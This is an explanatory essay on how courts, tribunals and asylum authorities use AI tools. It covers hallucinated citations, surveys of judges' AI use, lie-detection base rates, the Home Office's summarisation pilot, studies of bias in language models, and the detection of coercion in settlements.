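# Human Judgment and Human Review in AI-Assisted Dispute Resolution

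## How disputes are decided and where AI takes part

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding facts, applying law to them and issuing a binding result. Adjudicators include judges, who sit in courts; tribunal members, who sit in bodies with a narrower subject, such as employment or immigration; and arbitrators, who decide disputes privately because the parties agreed to use them instead of a court. An arbitrator's binding decision is called an award. Some courts were already using software to sort and route cases before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Since then, judges have also started using tools that summarise evidence, search for law and draft decisions. How concerning this is depends a good deal on which task the tool performs.

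*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, divides the software into two families. Predictive systems classify and forecast from past data, for instance by grouping appeals that raise the same question. Generative systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write new text. A large language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text during training, then uses them to build a reply one fragment at a time. It draws each fragment from a range of likely continuations, so the same question can get two different answers. The model can do this without looking anything up. Because legal citations also follow a pattern (two names, a year, a court), it can produce a well-formed citation to a case that never happened. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination.

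In January 2025 a South African judge, E Bezuidenhout, found that only two of the nine cases cited in one application existed. According to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, the judge then typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly replied that the case existed and was relevant. Legal research products reduce this problem by connecting the model to a database of real cases. But *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US judges, points out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided, are harder to eliminate.

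Judges often encounter fake citations. Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges in October 2026, and 196 of them had seen fake precedents generated by AI. The Korea Times' *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026) reports this as 80.7 per cent, but 196 is 54 per cent of 360, so the higher figure must describe a subgroup of about 243 judges.

### One small dispute, from claim to enforcement

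Suppose a café buys a coffee roaster for €9,000 from a manufacturer in a neighbouring country. The roaster stops working after five weeks. Under the contract, the manufacturer must repair defects "within a reasonable time", and the buyer must bring any claim within two years of delivery. The repair takes eleven weeks, and the café loses its wholesale customers in the meantime. The owner wants a refund and compensation for the lost sales. The manufacturer blames the café's wiring, and the owner sues.

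The court first needs to know that the claim is in time, which it can work out from the number of days between the delivery date and the filing date. Ferrari and colleagues count flagging late claims among the low-risk uses of AI, along with spotting that the same dispute is already before another court.

The owner then offers phone messages, photographs and an engineer's report as evidence, and the manufacturer objects that someone has edited one of the screenshots. The judge has to decide which evidence to admit. Software can transcribe recordings, translate messages, sort several hundred of them by date and flag files that show signs of tampering. Shanghai's System 206, which the city's courts, prosecutors and police developed with a technology company for criminal cases, helps judges authenticate evidence and labels each speaker in the hearing transcript by role.

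The judge then has to find the facts, such as whether a bad heating element or the wrong socket caused the failure. The owner says she followed the manual; the manufacturer's technician says she admitted to him that she hadn't. An AI tool can build a chronology, set the two statements side by side, list the points where they conflict and propose questions for the engineer. It can also get the record wrong. One judge who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it shows why summarizing is more than clerical help. Any summary also leaves things out, so the program that writes it makes a first selection of what matters, and a judge who reads only the summary will rely on that selection at every later step.

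The parties never chose a governing law (the legal system whose rules decide the dispute), so the judge must work out which country's contract law applies. She then has to find the relevant statute and precedents (earlier decisions that guide or bind later courts). US judges use AI most for this kind of legal research. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*, 2026).

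To apply the law, the judge must answer the question the parties are fighting about, which is whether eleven weeks was a reasonable time. She can use a tool to find earlier decisions on late repairs, or she can put the question to a language model. In China, judges upload a complaint or a hearing record to the Same Type Case Reference software, which retrieves similar judgments and can suggest an outcome. Ferrari and colleagues rate it as high-risk to use rulings in similar cases as models, because this comes close to the core of the judge's job.

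If the café wins, the judge chooses a remedy. She might order a refund, a reduction in price or damages for lost sales. A tool can calculate interest and work through the sales records, but those records can't establish whether the wholesale customers would have left anyway.

The judge then has to give reasons, so that the losing party can see why they lost and an appeal court can see whether the judge made a mistake. Generative AI is at its most fluent in writing these reasons. The state court of Rio de Janeiro built ASSIS, an assistant that drafts a decision from the case file and earlier case law when the judge requests it.

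If the manufacturer ignores the judgment, the café owner must ask a court, possibly one in the manufacturer's own country, to compel payment. Lawyers call a decision enforceable if a court can compel the losing party to comply. Software can search financial records for assets to seize, a use that Ferrari and colleagues also place at the low-risk end.

### Why some of these tasks resist automation

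If the judge in the café case reads a draft from ASSIS, changes two paragraphs and signs it, the decision is AI-assisted, because software did part of the work and a person held the authority to decide. If a program orders the refund and the order takes effect without any person deciding the case, the decision is machine-made. The distinction depends on who holds the authority, not on how much of the thinking the person did, so a judge who signs the draft unread has still, formally, made an AI-assisted decision. Decisions from the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator are also AI-assisted, because a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards.

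Institutional pressure can weaken a judge's authority to disagree with AI without removing it. In China, according to Ferrari and colleagues, judges can still disagree with an AI ruling, but in some contexts they must explain why in writing, and departing from the recommendation of Faxin, the Supreme People's Court's language model, triggers an alert to their supervisors. This account relies on public documents and secondary literature, and Ferrari and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese decisions AI has influenced.

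The kind of legal norm involved in the task also matters. The two-year limit in the roaster contract is a rule, so the answer follows once the dates are known. "Reasonable" is a standard, and so is "proportionate", which requires a measure to be no more severe than its purpose justifies. The adjudicator has to work out what a standard demands in each case. Rules suit software better, but the line between rules and standards can shift. If the two years ran from the day on which the owner *ought to have noticed* the defect, applying the deadline would involve applying a standard. And once courts have decided five hundred disputes about late repairs, "reasonable" may come to mean something close to a fixed number of weeks.

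There are three different reasons not to automate all dispute resolution, and arguments about AI judges go wrong when people shift from one to another.

One concern is that the system does the task unreliably. The standard example is invented precedents. There is reason to expect improvement here, because anyone with access to a law library can check whether a case exists, and developers can measure the error rate and reduce it. Evidence of unreliability also becomes outdated quickly. A January 2025 test of ChatGPT is a poor guide to how a current model connected to a legal database will perform.

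Another is that nobody can check whether the system did the task well. In the conflict between the owner and the technician, there is no record of what she said to him, so the court's finding becomes the official answer and there is nothing to compare it with. A developer can measure how often a model agrees with judges, but a model that repeats a judge's mistake would be scored as correct. Nobody checks human judges' findings about honesty against the truth either. Legal systems deal with this by requiring reasons, allowing appeals and having a named person answer for the result. A defender of machine decisions can fairly say that software permits a test no judge would undergo, which is to run the same case a thousand times with the owner's nationality changed and see whether the outcome changes. That test detects inconsistency and some kinds of bias, but it cannot establish that the owner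 was telling the truth.

The last answer is that the law or the parties reserve the task for a person. Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which administers the country's courts, bars judges from using generative AI to determine a legal outcome, however good its output is. Two companies can do the same privately by agreeing that a human arbitrator will hear their disputes. People can lift such a reservation when they choose to, unlike the lack of an answer key. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argues that litigants will start agreeing to machine decisions in routine cases.

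Better models reduce unreliability and may eliminate it for some tasks. But even if a model never invented a case or misread a transcript, the court would have no way to verify its view of the owner's honesty, and the model would have no authority to decide her claim. There is very little reason not to automate a task that a model can do reliably, that people can check, and that is not reserved for humans, such as subtracting one date from another.

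### How far courts have gone

The best figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley of Northwestern University and collaborators. In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6 per cent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. Research was the most common purpose, at 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Just 1.8 per cent used AI to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions. Two judges, also 1.8 per cent, ticked "make decisions", but the survey does not establish what they meant.

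The title of Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) overstates its results. When a later question offered the option "I don't use AI in my work", 51 per cent chose it, including fifteen judges who had just reported using some tool. The response rate of 22.3 per cent is a bigger problem. The researchers' margin of error, about nine percentage points, accounts only for chance variation among people who answer, not for the 390 who didn't. The true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of those 390 had ever used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, and the researchers admit that they cannot tell which way the bias runs, since enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply and quiet users less likely. The figure for use by clerks is even less reliable because it depends on what judges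 know about their own staff. The survey supports little more than the conclusion that over half of judges use AI, mostly occasionally.

English judges are adopting AI at a similar pace. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes pilots of AI for document summaries and transcription, where the AI is meant to support judges rather than replace them.

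AI use is much more common among judges in Brazil. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that the National Council of Justice surveyed 1,041 judges and 84 per cent said they used AI at work, up from 13.3 per cent in 2024. Among the users, 67.3 per cent have it draft procedural documents and 66.1 per cent have it summarise case files. More than half of all the judges surveyed therefore use AI for drafting, compared with 1.8 per cent in the American survey. Differences in the wording of the questions and the months between the two surveys may account for some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Workload explains a good part. Brazil has about 83 million pending cases and some 19,000 judges, and Ferrari and colleagues calculate that the average judge issues 8.6 final rulings every working day. Of the judges who use AI, 62.1 per cent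 never disclose this in their documents.

In China, the Supreme People's Court is leading the push to use AI in courts. It launched Faxin, its first proprietary large language model, in November 2024, according to Sprick (2026) in *AI for China's Courts*. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports. Shenzhen has gone furthest in using AI in daily court work. Its system covers 85 procedures from filing to the preparation of documents, and the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to Zheng (2026) in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. Dozens more cities are to get the system. The figures come from the Shenzhen court itself and have not been independently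 evaluated, and the number of cases per judge does not measure whether decisions got better or worse.

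## Deciding whom to believe

To settle whether the café owner followed the manual, the judge has to make a credibility assessment, which means deciding how far to believe her and the technician. A mistake will cost one side the price of a coffee roaster. An asylum officer makes the same sort of judgment about someone who says soldiers will kill him if he goes home. There is usually no second witness and little paperwork, so the outcome depends heavily on the claimant's testimony, as Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) points out.

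Adjudicators assess credibility by considering whether an account is consistent with itself and with the documents, whether it is plausible, what motive the person has to lie, and how the person behaves while speaking (demeanour). Software can do some of this very well from a transcript. It can compare every date in a 50-page interview with every other date, and with the dates in a passport or medical report if someone supplies those documents.

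Plausibility is harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the transcript, such as whether a militia stopped buses on a certain road one March. A language model's training data covers a great deal about the world, but it contains the least about places that few people write about. The transcript usually shows what a person stands to gain, but in asylum cases this motive barely helps identify who is lying, since honest and dishonest claimants both want to stay.

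A transcript loses almost all demeanour. A typist may note that the claimant cried, but won't record averted eyes or a nine-second pause. This probably matters less than it sounds, because demeanour is poor evidence of lying. DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible cues to deception. A few, such as vocal pitch, predicted lying, but according to *Deceptively simple* the link was so weak that they are almost useless in practice. The cues vary too much between people, and between one person's honest answers. Yet people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018), and an officer who watches a claimant's eyes may be worse informed than one who only reads the transcript.

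*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and criminal judges, classifies demeanour as "noise" and separates it from relevant facts that software doesn't detect, such as a defendant's remorse. It isn't obvious how a judge should tell the two apart, since remorse also shows in the face and voice. Roshan Melwani, who has worked with refugees at a human rights law firm, counts tears and stammers among the things that make testimony believable. Deception research gives little support for treating tears as proof of honesty or averted eyes as proof of lying. But an interviewer who notices these signs can offer a break or rephrase the question, which software analysing the transcript afterwards can't do.

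### Honest people contradict themselves

Since software is best at finding inconsistencies, it matters whether inconsistency is a good sign of lying. Often it isn't.

Melwani describes a Somali client, whom he calls AB, who needed several conversations before he could describe what his captors had done to him. His account in the last conversation included serious allegations that were missing from the first. Jane Herlihy and colleagues studied such changes in 2002 by interviewing Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice about the same events. The refugees' accounts often changed between interviews, and peripheral details changed more than central ones. This is a problem for asylum officers, who often test a story by asking about peripheral details.

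Translation also adds contradictions. An Afghan claimant may say that the police arrested him in 1395. That year of the Afghan solar calendar ran from March 2016 to March 2017, so one interpreter may write 2016 and another 2017. Many languages have separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but English uses "uncle" for both, so two men can look like one man who was in two places on the same night. A model that reads only the English transcript will correctly report a contradiction, even though it came from the translation and not the claimant. A multilingual model with access to the recording could find the interpreter's mistake, which is one of the uses that Verfassungsblog's contributors recommend.

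Culture mostly affects judgments of plausibility. Officers tend to judge an account by what they would have done or known themselves. They would have kept the arrest warrant, for example, and known their sister's date of birth. A language model's output may reflect similar expectations, because its training text over-represents some societies and contains little about others.

Software can also produce the inconsistency itself. Germany's asylum authority uses a program that estimates a claimant's dialect from a recording, so that officers can compare the result with the place he says he comes from. The authority ran 7,808 of these analyses in the first half of 2022. Collado Lopez, in a paper on AI in European asylum procedures, reports failure rates of 15 to 20 per cent for Arabic and 27 per cent for Persian dialects. An honest claimant whom the program places in the wrong region has to explain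 the mismatch.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many earlier studies, provides the standard human baseline for detecting lies. It covers 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, so they leaned towards believing people. Professional experience doesn't seem to help, as police officers and judges do no better than students.

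Sharing a language with the speaker may not help people detect lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 217 native Arabic speakers judged interviews in Arabic. They recognised 79 per cent of the truthful interviewees and 47 per cent of the liars.

These experiments used volunteers, and typically half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines what that even split implies for the results. Asylum officers may also be more inclined to disbelieve than the volunteers were. Verfassungsblog's contributors describe a "culture of disbelief" in many asylum systems, where claimants in effect have to dispel an official's suspicion. Such officers would catch more liars than the volunteers did, but they would also disbelieve more honest people. The 54 per cent figure is therefore good evidence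 that people have no special talent for detecting lies, but it isn't an error rate for asylum decisions.

Comparing judges with each other provides a different kind of evidence. American immigration courts assign cases to their judges largely at random, so over enough cases the judges in one building should see similar claimants. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian claimants while another granted it to 88 per cent. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about the law rather than about who was lying. But even without knowing which claimants were telling the truth, we can tell that the two judges can't both have been right about most of them.

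### Why a good lie detector makes bad accusations

Suppose an asylum office buys a lie detector that correctly identifies 80 per cent of liars and 80 per cent of honest people, far better than Bond and DePaulo's volunteers did. Suppose also that 10 per cent of claimants lie. Out of 1,000 claimants, 100 are lying, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 honest claimants. Of the 260 people flagged, only 80, or about 31 per cent, are lying.

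If *p* is the share of people who lie, *s* the share of liars whom the detector flags and *t* the share of honest people whom it clears, the chance that a flagged person is lying is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)). Here the chance is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent. If half of the claimants lied, as in the typical experiment, 80 per cent of the people flagged by the same detector would be lying. A company can therefore report a laboratory result accurately and still sell a product that is wrong about most of the people it flags. If 10 per cent of claimants lie and the office wants nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector must flag fewer than one in a hundred honest people.

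The detector does better at clearing people. Of the 740 claimants it doesn't flag, 720 (97 per cent) are honest. An office could more easily defend using it to approve claims quickly than to refuse them. But all these results depend on *p*, and nobody knows what share of asylum claimants lie.

Lie-detection software has struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy outside the conditions it was trained on. The EU funded the best-known European attempt, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software scored small movements of their faces. Its developers reported about 75 per cent accuracy in a test on 32 people. When a journalist from The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it marked four of her sixteen answers as false.

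Researchers have also trained language models to detect lies from words alone. In 2023 Loconte and colleagues trained FLAN-T5, a small model from Google, on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It was right roughly 80 per cent of the time when tested on the same kinds of statement. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, it did little better than chance. This suggests that it had learned signs of lying specific to each kind of statement rather than general ones. An asylum interview through an interpreter would be a new kind of statement for nearly any model trained today, because researchers don't have thousands of asylum interviews with reliable labels.

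Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran twelve experiments in which general-purpose AI, without special training, judged recordings of people. In recordings that resembled interrogations, it identified about 86 per cent of lies but only about 20 per cent of truths, because it judged most people to be lying. In more casual settings it leaned towards belief, as people do. The setting alone could therefore change which way the AI leaned, and it might lean towards disbelief in an asylum interview, which closely resembles an interrogation.

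The table applies these error rates to 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom are lying. It's only an illustration, since none of the rates come from asylum cases.

| Who or what judges | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that is right 80% of the time | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Volunteers in Bond and DePaulo | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| AI on interrogations, Markowitz and Levine | 86 | 725 | 11% |

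Choosing claimants at random would give 10 per cent. The hypothetical detector's 31 per cent looks dangerous on its own, but it is much better than the volunteers' 12 per cent, and anyone who cites the detector's figure against machines should cite the volunteers' figure too.

### What a summary does to an interview

The best-documented use of generative AI in asylum work involves software that doesn't judge honesty. The British interior ministry, the Home Office, gives its officers two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them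 find their way around the material.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Officers with AI summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Officers with summaries spent 23 minutes less on the transcripts on average, a reduction of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups, found similar quality in each, and attributed none of the failures to the tool.

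The quality result is weaker than it looks. Before any officer saw a summary, specialists read all of them and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore showed how officers decide with summaries that an expert has already checked, which is not how they work now. The survey also covered only 26 people, of whom 20 (77 per cent) said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and six (23 per cent) lacked full confidence in it. None of the officers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

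The summarisation tool went live in April 2026, and by July specialists had checked 203 of its summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed a first assessment. The specialists reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the 203. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, compares these figures with the pilot's 9 per cent and concludes that errors are more common in live use.

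That may be true, but the pilot and the live checks used different criteria. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request. A live summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that can't make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live failure rate may therefore leave out the errors that matter most for credibility.

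Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* also complains that specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries, a figure that rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months. This criticism is weaker, because a random sample of 203 gives the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there are. The ministry hasn't made clear whether the sample was random or how the specialists marked it, and these matter more than its size. The lack of feedback from officers is more worrying. If 15 per cent of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, officers received about 10,000 bad ones, but Illingworth found that they had sent only seven reports to the feedback inbox. They either didn't notice the faults or didn't bother to report them.

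In the written answer *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that officers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires officers to check the summary against the transcript. Both can be true, because an officer can read every page of a transcript while looking for the story she has already read in the summary. Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of transcript reading, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because an officer returning to a case after some weeks may read faster with an outline in her head. The pilot can't settle this, since officers logged their own times and nobody tested what they had missed.

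Melwani worries about small changes of wording, such as "stayed" for "hid". Suppose a claimant tells his interviewer that he hid in his uncle's cellar for three months while soldiers searched the town, and the summary reads "stayed with his uncle for three months". An officer who starts from the summary asks why he felt safe enough to stay. When he answers that he was in hiding, this looks to her like a new claim added under pressure, even though nothing in the summary was false. The transcript would clear this up, but the pilot's designers left page references out of the summaries to keep the tool simple, so she would have to search 50 pages for a word she has no reason to look for. The claimant would spot the problem immediately, but the Home Office doesn't show him the summary or tell him that one exists.

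The policy search tool influences the officer even earlier, while she prepares for the interview. About 12 of the 37 minutes it saved per case in the pilot came from this preparation. If its answer omits that a militia was active in the claimant's district, she will arrive thinking his story is implausible and will question him accordingly.

A tool that compared each new interview with an office's old ones and flagged similar claims would shape questions more directly. A match could mean that a smuggler sold both people the same story, but also that the same soldiers did the same thing to two families, or that the same interpreter favours certain phrases. If the tool compared summaries instead of transcripts, it would produce more false matches, because the summarising model tends to describe different lives in similar words. An officer who sees the flag will probably spend the interview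 trying to catch the claimant out and ask fewer questions about what happened to him. A frightened person who faces an hour of trick questions will give more inconsistent answers, which will seem to confirm the flag.

A refused claimant can appeal, but the judge who hears the appeal may also begin with a summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to produce case outlines, timelines and lists of disputed issues, but not to analyse evidence. They can also use it to compare a decision with the evidence and identify anything overlooked. This last use is the most promising because it brings material back to the judge's attention.

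### Language models as judges of character

A summary influences credibility indirectly. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested how language models judge people directly. The study used five models from 2025: two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu changed one irrelevant detail at a time, and each model answered every question roughly ten times.

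One experiment tested for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. In one version, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who gives it back. In the other, the classmate breaks it. Lucia acts the same way in both, so her character should get the same score. People in an earlier study rated the victim half a point higher on a nine-point scale of trustworthiness and morality. The models raised her score by between 0.5 (DeepSeek) and 1.9 points (Gemini).

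In an asylum case, this bias would help dishonest claimants as well as honest ones, and it would favor whoever describes the worst suffering.

Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, didn't rate a sexual assault victim lower who had first consented to intimacy. The evidence for this is weak. Only the two ChatGPT versions scored both kinds of victim, since the other models refused at least one of the questions. Both versions gave every victim the top score of 9, so the test can't show whether they would have ranked one victim above another.

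The halo effect, in which one impressive trait influences the judgment of everything else, was weaker in AI models than in people. Liu varied whether an expert witness in a capital case came from Yale or Ohio State. In an earlier study with human jurors, the witness's prestige shifted the likelihood of a death sentence by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. For the four models that answered, the average shift was 0.1 to 0.6 points, though individual answers ranged from 3 to 9. When a company being ordered to pay compensation was prestigious, most models set the award about twice as high, and Gemini set it three times as high.

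Liu wrote the paper at a high school and used only a handful of stories and few runs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the paper does show that replacing a person with a model can reduce one bias while increasing another.

### Would a consistent machine be fairer?

People are bad at detecting lies, and the outcome of a claim depends on which judge hears it. Liu cites research showing that asylum judges were less likely to grant a claim if they had just granted the previous one. A model that processes each case separately can't make that mistake. Defenders of machine decisions conclude that even a mediocre model would be fairer than human judges as long as it treated everyone alike.

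The argument is strong because fairness partly means treating like cases alike. Two Colombians with the same story shouldn't get different answers because they went to different courtrooms. A model can also give inconsistent answers, as Liu's results show, but developers can remove much of this inconsistency by averaging many runs.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by refusing everyone. To find out whether a model is more accurate than the officers it would replace, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, which they call ground truth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focus on criminal risk assessment because a court can predict whether a defendant will miss his trial, release him and see whether he turns up. Even in this field, comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, partly because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would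 have done if released.

The problem is much worse in asylum cases. If an officer grants a claim, the claimant stays and nobody learns what would have happened to him at home. If she refuses it and he goes back, governments rarely check what happens to him. Even a reliable report that he is safe wouldn't prove that the refusal was right, because the legal test is whether he faced a real risk, and people who face real risks often escape harm. A successful appeal only shows that a second official disagreed with the first. A model trained on past decisions would learn some compromise between the Miami judge who granted 5 per cent of claims and the one who granted 88 per cent, and nobody could tell how close that compromise was to the truth.

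Human officers have not been proven accurate either, so nobody can justify keeping them on grounds of accuracy. But an unusually harsh officer's mistakes affect only the claimants who come before her, and those who appeal will probably have a different decision-maker. If a model misinterprets one dialect, it will rate that dialect's speakers as not credible in every office in the country, and again on appeal if the tribunal uses the same model. Once found, this error is easier to correct than an officer's harshness, but finding it could take years when nobody can check which claimants told the truth.

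Verfassungsblog's contributors prefer to use the software on decision-makers rather than claimants. A program could alert an officer who has refused an unusual number of claims in a row, or present the best case for the opposite result before she signs a decision. Developers can build either tool without knowing which claimants are lying, and an officer who ignores the alert is no worse off than she would be without it.

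## Recognising coercion and unequal power

People who sign a settlement are normally bound by it, even if they later regret it. A court may set it aside for coercion, which is pressure that makes a person's agreement involuntary. But almost everyone who settles a lawsuit is under some pressure, so courts, including those in England, require particular facts to find coercion.

To prove duress, a party must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, usually a threat, and that it led her to agree. A threat to break someone's arm is always illegitimate, but a threat to sue usually isn't. If the threat was only to the party's business or finances, she must also show that she had no reasonable alternative.

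Undue influence doesn't require a threat. A party can prove it directly by showing that someone improperly pressured her. Alternatively, under the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), she can show that she trusted the other person to look after her financial affairs and that the deal calls for an explanation. That person must then produce evidence that she decided freely, for instance that she took independent advice.

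Coercive control is a feature of a relationship rather than of a single deal. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) follows the sociologist Evan Stark in describing it as a lasting pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that wears away a person's freedom. In England and Wales it is a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2015. The court must find that the defendant repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced a partner, former partner or relative, and knew or ought to have known that this would seriously affect the victim. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. Such a finding does not cancel a settlement by itself, but it can help to prove duress or undue influence.

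All of this is hard to prove because successful coercion leaves a record that looks like consent. A threat that works may leave only a signature, without the argument or call to the police that a failed threat might have led to. Chang and colleagues tested chatbots with a request for such a record, in which a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone asks for help with a letter that apologises for objecting and takes all the blame. If the chatbot writes it, a judge who later reads the letter will see a warm, articulate statement of consent.

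### A signed settlement and a frightened party

Suppose Ruth and Colin divorce after eleven years. Their house is worth £300,000 after the mortgage. Under the settlement, Colin keeps it and pays Ruth £15,000, and the children change homes every Sunday at his front door. The file holds 4,000 messages between them, mostly about school runs and shopping, and none contains an insult or threat. Four months after signing, Ruth asks the court to set the settlement aside, saying she signed because she was afraid of Colin.

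A system that reads only the documents would find plenty of evidence of consent. It could flag that Ruth received 5 per cent of the value of the house, but people accept bad terms for many reasons, including guilt and impatience. A trained interviewer would speak to Ruth in private and ask about anything missing from the documents.

| What the system would see | What the interviewer would ask | What the answer would change |
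|---|---|---|
| Colin's proposal, and Ruth's "Fine by me x" nine minutes later | What happened the last time you said no to him? | If he locked her in the house, this supports duress. If he grumbled and dropped the subject, it doesn't. |
| £15,000 for her share of the house | Who worked out the figures? | If Colin ran all their finances and she trusted him, he must explain the deal. If she knew the value and wanted a quick exit, the settlement probably stands. |
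| Her email declining legal advice | Who wrote this, and who else could read your email? | If Colin dictated it, it becomes evidence against him. If she wanted to save the fee, it helps him. |
| No police or medical reports | Has he ever pushed you, held you down or choked you? | A yes gives the court incidents to investigate. A no still leaves room for control without violence. |
| Frequent messages asking where she is | What would happen if you turned your phone off? | If she fears the consequences, the Sunday handovers may be unsafe, whatever happens to the money. |
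| Four months of silence | Why are you telling us now? | If she has just moved somewhere he can't find her, the delay fits fear. If the house has just risen in value, it may fit regret. |

Colin may deny all of it, and the judge must then decide whom to believe, but she at least knows what the dispute is about.

Ruth might also answer that she signed because she couldn't afford a trial and a court official had urged them both to settle. That pressure is real, but Colin didn't create it, and a court would probably uphold the settlement. Courts encourage settlement because trials are slow and expensive, which puts the most pressure on whoever has less money. Software could add to it. If a tool reports that people in Ruth's position win 30 per cent of the time, she may give up, even though the past cases behind that figure may have been missing the same kind of evidence as hers. A company that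 measured its settlement software by the share of cases settled would count her nine-minute reply as a success.

### Screening before mediation

The best evidence on how to ask about abuse comes from family mediation, in which a neutral person helps separating parents negotiate but can't impose a result. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier study of couples in marital therapy. When a form asked about major problems in the marriage, 6 per cent of wives mentioned violence. In separate interviews that asked directly about physical abuse, 44 per cent reported it, and 53 per cent reported it on a checklist of specific acts.

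Ballard and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 61 pairs of parents in Indiana. The mediators, most of them law students with training in partner violence, searched court records and asked general questions about conflict. In 30 randomly chosen cases, the parents also privately completed a questionnaire that listed acts such as hitting and choking. The mediators never saw these questionnaires. At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of the 30 cases. Of these 20, mediators recorded no violence in 11, were unsure about three and identified violence in six. A combined score for the severity and frequency of the violence did not predict which cases they noticed.

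The questionnaire answers aren't proof either, because nobody checked them. More fathers than mothers reported violence by the other parent (17 of 29 against 11 of 30), although the difference could be due to chance. But 14 mothers reported fear, compared with three fathers. A system that counted only violent acts could therefore mistake the less powerful parent for the more powerful one.

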